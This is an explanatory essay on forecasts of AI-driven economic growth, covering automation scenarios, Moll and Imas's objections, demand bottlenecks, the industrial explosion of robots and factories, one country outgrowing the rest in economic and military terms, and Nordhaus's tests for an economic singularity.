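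Nearly all of the extra output in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital. Their income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. Compared with the same scenario without AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations, where labor has become scarce.

Many displaced office workers also stay unemployed for some time, because a software engineer can't immediately become an electrician. By the paper's equations, output would be a little over 40% higher if they all changed jobs immediately, so slow job changes eliminate about a quarter of the gain.

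These scenarios would change little if AI never did better work than humans. The model assumes that AI does office work at a lower cost per task, and an AI bookkeeper that is no better than a human one can do that. The extreme scenario assumes larger savings than field trials have found so far, but cheaper computation could provide them.

### Who pays for the machines

The results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it, which puts output in the extreme scenario 32% above the path without AI. If supply rose by only 1%, output would be 21% above that path. If capital were available without limit at today's rental price, output would be 43% above it.

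Even the paper's chosen response looks generous. In its extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up worth about four years of output. If that stock grows as fast as output and 5% of it wears out each year, investment is more than 80% of output, compared with 24% in the economy without AI.

Korinek and colleagues don't model saving. They allow for money from abroad, but foreign investors would then have to finance most of the new data centers and equipment. The researchers concede that they assume a larger supply of capital than five years of saving at past rates would produce, but they justify this by pointing out that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it on a world market.

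### Why growth surges and then fades

Growth of 15% in one country is only half the rate that counts as explosive growth for the world, and it would not last. With 38% of human work out of AI's reach and σ at 0.5, the model's equations limit output to about seven times its level without AI, even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker moved to physical work and capital stayed as cheap as it is now. (The 19% that Jones and Tonetti calculated for unlimited cognitive work assumes a lower σ and that nobody changes jobs.) At the pace of the extreme scenario, the economy would reach that limit in the early 2040s. Growth would then fall back toward its old rate, because output would be limited by physical work that people still had to do, such as wiring buildings and driving trucks.

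The surge also comes from the rates of AI improvement and adoption that Korinek and colleagues choose as inputs to the model. Higher output doesn't speed up AI in the model, so neither of the two feedback loops behind explosive growth can operate.

Research adds very little for a similar reason. The country spends a set share of its output on research, about 3.5% in 2024 and rising slowly, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, output and research both grow by about a third. New ideas then raise the productivity of labor by 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be. With returns to research, r, of 0.35, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger if research stayed a third higher forever, but that would take decades.

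This effect is small partly because the model assumes that research involves the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, including laboratory work that AI cannot do. Software research is nearly all cognitive work, so the small effect does not contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. In the model, new ideas make people better at their jobs but never automate tasks, and improvements in AI itself are part of the assumed scenario. The paper therefore calls its estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound" and says that the model cannot produce the research-driven explosion in Korinek's earlier work with Davidson.

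The other large omission is robots, which is the main reason the scenarios stop in 2030. In slides for a 2026 talk, published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists "self-replicating robotics" among the developments to expect soon, along with the loops between AI and research. The model also holds machines' productivity fixed on work they already did before 2024, which lowers growth further.

Some of the omissions make growth look too fast. People who expect to be much richer may save less today, which would make capital scarcer. According to the paper, including this effect could raise the return to capital substantially. The model also assumes that someone always buys the output.

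### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

The economist Ben Moll and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, expect AI to become far more capable very soon. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% in rich countries extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and they accept that standard growth theory allows much higher rates.

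They first advise thinking about levels instead of growth rates. If people expect to be twice as rich in 15 years, they expect growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a useful check on careless forecasts but weak evidence against the models. A tenfold rise sounds absurd mainly because no rich country has experienced one, and the models predict something unprecedented. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu noted that poorer countries have had double-digit growth many times while catching up. Their experience shows that an economy can build factories and retrain workers that fast, but not that it can do so with technology nobody has used before.

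The main argument is that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at the same time:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks carried out with AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

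### How fast firms adopt AI

The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. Those firms employed 32% of workers. But these firms may use AI for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of all tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of these, so AI performed roughly 1.4% of the work in the economy.

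From that starting point, the share of work that AI performs would have to double about every 28 months to reach the modest scenario by 2030, every 14 months to reach the substantial one, and every nine or ten months to reach the extreme one. According to the paper, 1.4% is on the low side because the estimate gives half weight to AI that assists a worker and leaves out tasks for which few people use AI. A higher starting point would make the extreme scenario somewhat easier to reach.

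Past technologies usually spread more slowly than this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan treats AI as a normal technology, which takes time to change how people work, but makes an exception for a future break from this pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

The best reply is that automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all work, which is enough for 15% growth. Potlogea and Ho found growth above 20% in *GATE* when AI could do 30% of tasks, though only because the simulation invests enormous sums. Both results depend on rapid automation. Software has an advantage here over electric motors or tractors, because a company that already uses an AI system can switch to a better one without rebuilding its offices. The first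 switch, from people to AI, usually takes much longer because the company has to reorganize its work.

Regulation could slow the process further. The cognitive group includes law, medicine and teaching, where the state often decides who may do the work. Moll and Imas's claim covers only 10 to 15 years, so Erdil and Besiroglu's point that restrictions would have to last for decades to prevent explosive growth is a weak reply to it. If licensing boards and courts took ten years to accept AI lawyers and doctors, those professions would add little to growth in that period.

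### Messy jobs and human services

Moll and Imas doubt that people will keep spending on whatever machines can make. They mention three things people spend money on that might escape automation: messy jobs, goods whose value depends on a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs.

Some jobs are hard to automate because they mix many duties. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, describes a new book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive AI than the hardest ones. Even if AI does nine tenths of a messy job, a person may still have to be on hand for the rest. Employers could redesign the job, as factories did when they replaced craftsmen with assembly lines, but that takes time.

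Human relationships may be a more lasting obstacle, because better machines would not remove it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that once machines make most products cheaply, people will spend a growing share of their income in a "relational sector", buying things such as handmade goods partly because a human did the work. Imas compares this change to the shift of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

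Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, starts from the same pattern in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She objects that economists mostly study how AI could raise productivity and seldom ask what people will want from it. In her account, growth comes from problems that people still want solved. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, it stops driving growth, however essential it remains.

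Printing is one of Coyle's examples. A monk in the fifteenth century needed about two years to copy and decorate a manuscript, and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's press, printers were making millions of books a year. Printing accounts for about 0.5% of British output today, though a monk might have predicted that it would become the main driver of the economy.

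Electricity generation accounts for about 2% of the economy. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, a fall by a factor of more than 20,000. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way and value to shift toward human relationships.

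How much such a shift slows growth depends on its size. National statistics weight the growth of each industry by what people spend on it. Suppose that the output of automated industries grows by 30% a year while human services do not grow at all. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Share of spending on human services | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 9% |
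| 90% | 3% |

To keep growth below 10%, human services would have to take up two thirds of all spending, which is more than workers' entire share of income today. That seems unlikely within 15 years. But if the automated industries grew by only 15% a year, a third would be enough to keep growth below 10%. The objection is therefore a much better reason to think growth might be 8% instead of 15% than to rule out very fast growth.

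Those who expect faster growth can also reply to Coyle that AI able to do whatever a competent person can would, unlike a printing press, work on the next problem too. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. That result requires buyers to accept the machines' work. Coyle's point still holds where customers insist on a human, and it is stronger when AI does only office work, because physical work then remains scarce as well.

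This objection is also about measured output. If people spent most of their income on live music and personal tutors, measured growth could be modest even while automated factories produced far more than before.

### The demand problem

Moll and Imas's third assumption is that someone will buy the output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) examines it in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Rungcharoenkitkul argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, which shrinks the consumer market and reduces the reward for further innovation in AI.

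An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen:

1. An economy produces 100 units a year. People consume 75, and firms invest 25.
2. A company can automate one more task at a cost of 3.2. It expects to earn 5% of consumer spending, or 3.75, so it goes ahead.
3. Other companies do the same. Output rises to 120, but production now needs so many machines that half of it goes into investment. People consume only 60.
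4. The next company could automate another task at the same cost of 3.2, but it would earn only 3.0. It doesn't invest.

Automation then stops, although the technology to continue exists. A company that expects the smaller market may hold back even earlier. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes the same mechanism and simulates it in an economy with two kinds of households, one of which spends more of any extra income than the other. The difference matters because automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital. The simulations show only that weak demand could stop an AI boom, since the demand bottleneck is one of several possible futures, along with business as usual, a limited rise in productivity and a transformed economy.

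The extreme Anthropic Institute scenario seems vulnerable to this problem. In it, workers' total income hardly rises and investment takes up more than 80% of output. If the United States had to finance all of that investment itself, people would consume less than a third of what they would have consumed without AI. Foreign capital could help finance it in one country, but not in the whole world at once.

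However, companies also buy investment goods. A company that finds a cheaper way to make chips can sell them to other companies, and in the example the market for investment goods grew from 25 to 60. Demand is also less of a problem if growth is fast enough. If automation had doubled output to 200 and half of it still went into investment, people would consume 100, more than at the start, and the next task would be worth automating. In the earlier example with machine workers at $10,000 each, people always consume three quarters of output, so the consumer market grows by 28% a year, as fast as output. Weak demand is more likely to stop a boom in its early years, when firms are investing heavily and most of the extra output has yet to arrive.

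Governments and central banks could also act. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, likewise find that automation may cause a slump, because workers spend more of their income than owners do. In their model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by making credit cheaper, though AI makes it harder in the short run to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a case in which rich owners already have nearly everything they want and spend little of their gains. Cheaper credit might not change their spending much, but taxes and transfers would move the money to people who would spend it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of output would fully compensate cognitive workers in the extreme scenario, but they add that no country has ever made transfers that large in response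 to new technology.

### Cyberattacks and research

The fourth assumption is stricter than double-digit growth requires. An economy that grows 15% a year for ten years ends up about four times as large. Cyberattacks would lower the average to 10% only if they left output at the end of the decade 36% below what it would have been. A catastrophe could cause losses that large, but ordinary incidents would have a much smaller effect. Fear of attacks might reduce growth more than the damage itself if banks and power companies kept AI away from their most important systems. They would have reason to do so because, as Jones argues, an attacker has to break only one link in a chain.

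Double-digit growth doesn't require the fifth assumption, explosive technological progress. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% although the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Growth that keeps accelerating does require it, and Moll and Imas have a stronger case when they apply the assumption to the forecasts they quote of 30% growth a year or an economy that doubles annually. People who expect those rates respond with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. It is still unknown whether this extends to research in laboratories and factories.

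Treating the five assumptions as independent may also understate the chance that all of them hold. If each had an independent 60% chance, the chance of all five holding would be only 8%. But AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and fast automation would enlarge the market for its products. Several assumptions might also fail together, because widespread unemployment or a major cyberattack could lead governments to restrict AI.

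### The bet

In August 2026 Moll bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which use US output per person, adjusted for inflation. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Recovery from a recession therefore doesn't count toward the 15%. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population, even if statisticians someday include them.

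Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked a total of $60,000 on fast growth. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho $200,000. At these four-to-one odds, the bet favors the fast-growth side if the chance of such a year is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below. Neither side has to believe the chance is exactly 20%.

The bet tests a narrower claim than the one in Moll and Imas's essay. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, while MacAskill wins the bet only if growth reaches 15% within a little over seven. If the US economy grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll would collect $10,000 from MacAskill even though growth had passed the essay's 10% threshold. MacAskill would narrowly win under the extreme Anthropic Institute scenario. Its 15.4% is a continuous rate, equal to about 16% per person over a full year, so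 the bet would end in early 2030.

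## Robots, factories and military power: the industrial explosion

Growth fades in the Anthropic Institute scenarios because people still have to do physical work, such as wiring buildings and driving trucks. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine what might happen if robots did that work too. They define an industrial explosion as a loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. This describes in physical terms the loop in which output pays for more machine workers.

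Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the automation of office work and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost as soon as it is trained, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. They call their paper a rough research note, and its numbers could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

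### Three stages

At first, people still do the physical work and AI directs them, for instance by watching through a phone's camera and advising each worker in real time. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to get a twelvefold increase in output, which they round to ten. Making the average worker as productive as the best would roughly double output, and running the average firm as well as the top firms would triple it. Output would double again if office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work.

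Even a tenfold gain looks high. In the standard production function, doubling the number of workers without adding equipment raises output by only 59%, and top firms probably owe part of their lead to better machines, which advice cannot replace. The gain also comes only once. Human-level AI would be enough to push office workers into manual jobs, but the other gains depend on AI directing workers at least as well as today's best managers do.

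In the next stage robots replace the workers. No single robot would copy itself. A whole set of factories would do so together, each making parts for machines that the others use. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, and they do it in two ways:

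1. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If factories made nothing but more factories, they would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Better management by AI might make them two to four times as productive, which shortens this to a year or less.
2. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and gets twice as much done per hour, does the work of six people, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But rapid growth also requires new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. AI that took over the office work in robot production might halve it again.

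The main text's final estimate of the doubling time is about a year, though the appendix's is "a few years". Both calculations assume AI that outperforms ordinary workers and managers. Without that advantage, the first gives a doubling time of about two years, and in the second the robot takes ten months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories. Doubling every two years is still growth of 41% a year, so this stage could be explosive with human-level AI.

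Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on cost records from other industries. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots would mathematically reach infinity in six years.

Growth must reach a limit before then, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate it. In their last stage, nanotechnology, the machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. But these machines would have a harder task than fruit flies, because they would have to make everything in a modern economy as well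 as copies of themselves. A great many human-level researchers might eventually design such machines, but this stage depends on science that does not exist yet.

### Counting what factories need

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. He assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, with no other new technology and no superintelligence, so his result applies almost directly to human-level AI.

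Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. In an economy with a single product, the calculation would be

g = (1 − m − d) / e

where g is the growth rate, m is the amount of the product used up in making one more unit, d is the amount that replaces worn-out equipment, and e is the equipment needed to make one unit a year. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of equipment, and requires equipment worth 75 cents. If people reinvest everything, the economy grows by 0.45/0.75, or 60% a year. (The numbers are illustrative.) With 400 industries, m, d and e become large tables, and Binder solves for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

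Robots and chips replace workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because it must also build machine tools, metals, power plants and buildings, and robots are a small part of the total. For the same reason, even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) adds the obstacles one at a time and assumes that factories run as hard as they would in an emergency.

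| What the calculation includes | Time to double | Growth over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots and chips | 11 months | 120% |
| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 14 months | 80% |
| Also consumption by people | 2.2 years | 38% |

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how the present US economy could become such an economy without lowering anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months because they are such a small part of the economy now. Utilities are the slowest because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. If people reinvest half of output and construction causes delays of half a year, utilities double in 4.3 years and again in the next 2.3. That is growth of about 17% a year, followed by 35%, so growth measured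 by energy would not be explosive for the first four years.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables don't show when robots will be able to do all this work or whether factory owners would reinvest so much.

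### Factories, chips and energy

Construction delays matter most at the start. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. Binder reports that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and robots working day and night might make that speed normal. Even so, with average delays of up to half a year, the first doubling of utilities takes about four years instead of 2.4.

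One reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, but admitted that he had not studied them in detail and that the problem might not show up in the tables because they group chips into a larger industry. The researcher Carl Shulman gives a rough estimate of the cost of expanding chip production in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plants worth about $100 billion. To pay for a second set of plants out of one year's sales, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Customers could afford that if a $30,000 chip did work worth $100 an hour, because 300 hours of work would cover its old price.

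However, money may not be enough if the machines that make chips take years to build. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown faster than anything in Binder's table, which is encouraging, but robots would have to compete with data centers for the same chips.

Energy sets a firmer limit. If a solar panel takes a year to produce the energy that went into making it, an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than 100% a year, however cheap everything else becomes. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* extends this calculation to all the inputs of a power system and gets 1.6 years for solar power at today's costs, which limits growth to 64% a year. Including the rest of the economy, Binder finds a doubling time of about 17 months on solar power, compared with seven months on fossil fuels. Both figures assume factories without offices, parking lots and other things that only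 human workers need, one of the savings Binder describes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

Binder also sketches thin solar panels that last only a year and could reproduce themselves within weeks. They would need cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so they are weak evidence about the early years of an industrial explosion.

### Inputs that nobody can expand

Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Copper would last longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ordinary solar plants would need 20 billion tons of copper to raise the world's energy supply a hundredfold. Reserves and other deposits, including undiscovered ones, come to about 6.6 billion tons, enough for roughly five doublings of the energy supply. Mining companies could turn to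 poorer ore, and manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminum, which is far more abundant. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.

Land is harder to replace. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, and people now use 18. The difference is a little over eight doublings, so if energy use doubled every year, the panels needed to supply it would fill all the land in less than nine years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a hundredfold increase would need less than 2% of the ocean's area, but it counts nearly all the sunlight that falls there as usable energy. By Binder's figures, the same increase would need about 30% of the land.

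A fixed input hardly slows growth at first. Suppose natural resources earn 5% of income, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is 0.5. With capital, resources and output all starting at 1, output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/N)

K is capital, including robots, and N is the supply of natural resources, which stays at 1. People reinvest 65% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

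| Capital | Output | Growth of output per year | Share of income that goes to resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 57% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 47% | 14% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 26% | 34% |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1% | 84% |

Growth stays above 30% until output has risen about sixfold, and output can never rise more than twentyfold. If people found good substitutes for the scarce resource, σ would be higher and growth would slow later. This suggests that natural limits would eventually end an industrial explosion but wouldn't prevent one from starting.

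Governments could stop the industrial explosion sooner by refusing permits. Shulman replies that some government would always have an enormous incentive to allow the building, citing the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai as a place to do business. Rejecting robot factories might leave a country poor and defenseless next to one that welcomed them, whereas countries that rejected nuclear power gave up only somewhat cheaper electricity. But a small country that welcomed the factories would depend on imported chips and machine tools, which larger countries could refuse to sell. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could succeed if it had a long head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it, though those conditions would be hard to meet.

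### When one country grows faster

Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%. After t years, the first economy is (1.30/1.03)^t times as large as the second. If the faster-growing country spends 3% of its output on its armed forces each year, the slower one has to spend a rising share of its own output to match that spending.

| Years | Size of the faster economy relative to the slower one | Share of output the slower country must spend to keep up |
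|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10 | 10.3 | 31% |
| 15 | 33 | 99% |

After five years the slower country could keep up by making a military effort like that of the United States in the 1950s. After ten years it would need something like the mobilization of the Second World War, when military spending took more than a third of American output and yearly aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944. After fifteen years it could not keep up at all. If the faster country mobilized too, it would be far ahead much sooner.

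A smaller difference in growth matters much less. In simulations by RAND, an American policy research organization, an economy that adopts AI agents that can match people and copy themselves could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. After ten years, a country growing at 6.8% a year would have an economy only 44% larger than one that started at the same size and grew at 3%.

The gap also stops widening once the slower country starts to grow as fast. If it adopts the same technology after five years, the leader's economy stays 3.2 times larger for as long as both grow at 30%. Binder calculates that a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much if economies double every year. At ordinary growth of 3%, the same head start means 6% more production. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens even if the delay stays constant. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*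 compares this to cyclists on a descent, where the leader picks up speed first and pulls away from riders who pedal just as hard.

How much a country saves could matter as much as when it adopts the technology. In Binder's model, if one of two equal countries with the same technology reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. Authoritarian governments may find it easier to hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such governments could win the industrial race even after losing the race to build AI.

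### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Davidson extends this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a large country grows faster than a small one even with the same technology. On Davidson's curve, a country with an output of 1 grows 3% a year at first, and a country half as large grows 1.5%. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 11 times after 30.

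Countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

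No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world market would reduce a country's output, to a third of its previous level in Davidson's example. But an economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government that wanted dominance might accept the loss. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers, so the robots might mostly be built abroad. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

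A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world in that time, its capital would have to double every month. If its capital took a year to double, it would have less than $2 trillion after nine months.

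*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies in thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The follower sometimes catches up, but sometimes even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. That dominance can come from AI that improves itself, but also from reinvestment or from what the leader learns by using its AI widely. However, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so the model applies only once the remaining human tasks no longer matter.

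### From economic lead to military power

A larger economy can produce more weapons of existing kinds. Early in the Cold War, American military planners adopted input-output tables to work out how fast industry could return to war production. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers to make these weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could become a major military power. An arms race would also provide a buyer for all the output, since governments can always order more.

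AI could also speed up weapons research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Shulman points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of perhaps a few decades contributed to casualty ratios of hundreds to one. At ten times the usual pace, a country could gain a 30-year lead in a little over three years. New weapons would still have to be tested and produced, so the military advantage would lag behind the research. The quality of the researchers matters more for this route than for the others, as it does in AI research.

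The quickest military change might come from using AI as staff. Armed forces never have enough analysts, planners and operators, and each one takes years to train. Merely competent AI could read reports that nobody has time for now and keep thousands of supply plans up to date. Much of this is office work, so it could begin years before robots had enlarged the economy. With competent AI operators, equipment would also no longer need to carry a person or communicate with one.

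### What an economic lead may not buy

Military procurement is slow: the US government chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. If it takes five years to turn output into usable forces, the country that is 10.3 times richer after ten years has only a 3.2-fold military advantage by then. The delay is shorter for weapons already in production, so an industrial lead is more useful in a long war than in a short one.

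Nuclear weapons limit what even a large advantage can achieve. A country with a tenth of its rival's output can still destroy the rival's cities if a few of its missiles get through. Shulman thinks deterrence could fail if one side could afford thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other. That requires a far greater lead than any in the table above. An economy growing 30% a year takes 30 years to become a thousand times as large as a rival growing 3% a year, and one that doubles every year takes about ten. The weaker side could see this coming and might be tempted to act before it lost its deterrent, so rapid growth could make war more likely well before either side had a decisive advantage.

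Greater numbers also help less in contests that depend on the best performer. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Breaking a code or outwitting an enemy commander may be similar, since a thousand mediocre plans are no help if the enemy has one that defeats them all. But numbers can partly make up for less skill. Kasparov's game lasted four months and was close, and Shulman notes that a small AI system used many times can sometimes replace a larger one used less often.

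### What a human-level ceiling would slow

If AI never exceeded human ability, the industrial explosion would probably still happen, but more slowly. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that his basic argument does not require AI to be more capable than people, because a million times as many machines can do proportionally more work. If the limit on ability lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, a country with a two-year head start would have twice its rival's industrial capacity instead of four times. Slower growth would also give rivals more time to copy the technology and governments more time to negotiate.

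That extra time could be valuable, because Sytsma finds that a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small. Acting late is least effective against a lead that comes from AI rapidly improving itself, and a ceiling would make that kind of lead harder to get. An advantage built on investment and widespread use could still arise under a ceiling, but in Sytsma's model the follower can delay or avoid it.

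A human-level ceiling on AI would affect weapons research and contests of skill the most, and the production of existing weapons the least. The ceiling would also have to apply to everyone, because a country that kept its AI at human level could have more factories than its rival and still lose to better weapons or better plans. Each side would therefore want proof that the other was keeping to the limit. Shulman sees some room for such agreements, because each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant. He adds that the blocs would need trust and a way to verify compliance before the race became close.

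## What history and the 2026 national accounts show: Nordhaus's tests

No country has had an industrial explosion, so any early evidence of one has to come from the trends that would lead up to it. The economist William Nordhaus worked out which trends to look for. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asks whether information technology is about to make the US economy accelerate, and concludes that it is not. He uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, so output does not have to become infinite. The figures below come from the paper's first version, Nordhaus (2015), whose data mostly end between 2012 and 2014.

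### The model behind the tests

The model has a fixed number of workers and a stock of information capital, such as computers and software, that becomes 10% more productive every year. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two. If σ is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks and better computers eventually stop mattering. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises toward 100%, and growth approaches

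growth of output = h + s·(Y/K) − d

where h is the 10% improvement, s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Y/K also rises by 10% a year, because each machine keeps getting better. Suppose s·(Y/K) is 10% when capital's share gets close to 100%, and d is 5%. Output then grows by 15% a year, by 25% seven years later and by 45% seven years after that. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that growth accelerates here even though the pace of innovation never changes.

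Nordhaus sets σ to 1.25. In his model, raising capital's share from a third to 80% then takes about 33,000 times as much information capital per worker, adjusted for quality. If the number of machines grows by 5% a year and their quality improves by 10% a year, that takes about 70 years. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, so economists would have decades of warning.

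As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine that does the same work at lower cost counts as an improvement, so limiting AI to human-level ability would make little difference to these equations.

### The results as of 2015

| What should happen before growth takes off | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a rising share of their money on products that quickly get cheaper | Changes in spending slowed growth slightly, by at most 0.1 points a year | Negative |
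| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80% around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, but only 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
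| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | About 5% in 1960 and 10% in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Wages grow faster | Up 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, but only 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results are weak. Nordhaus notes that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen, and that some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

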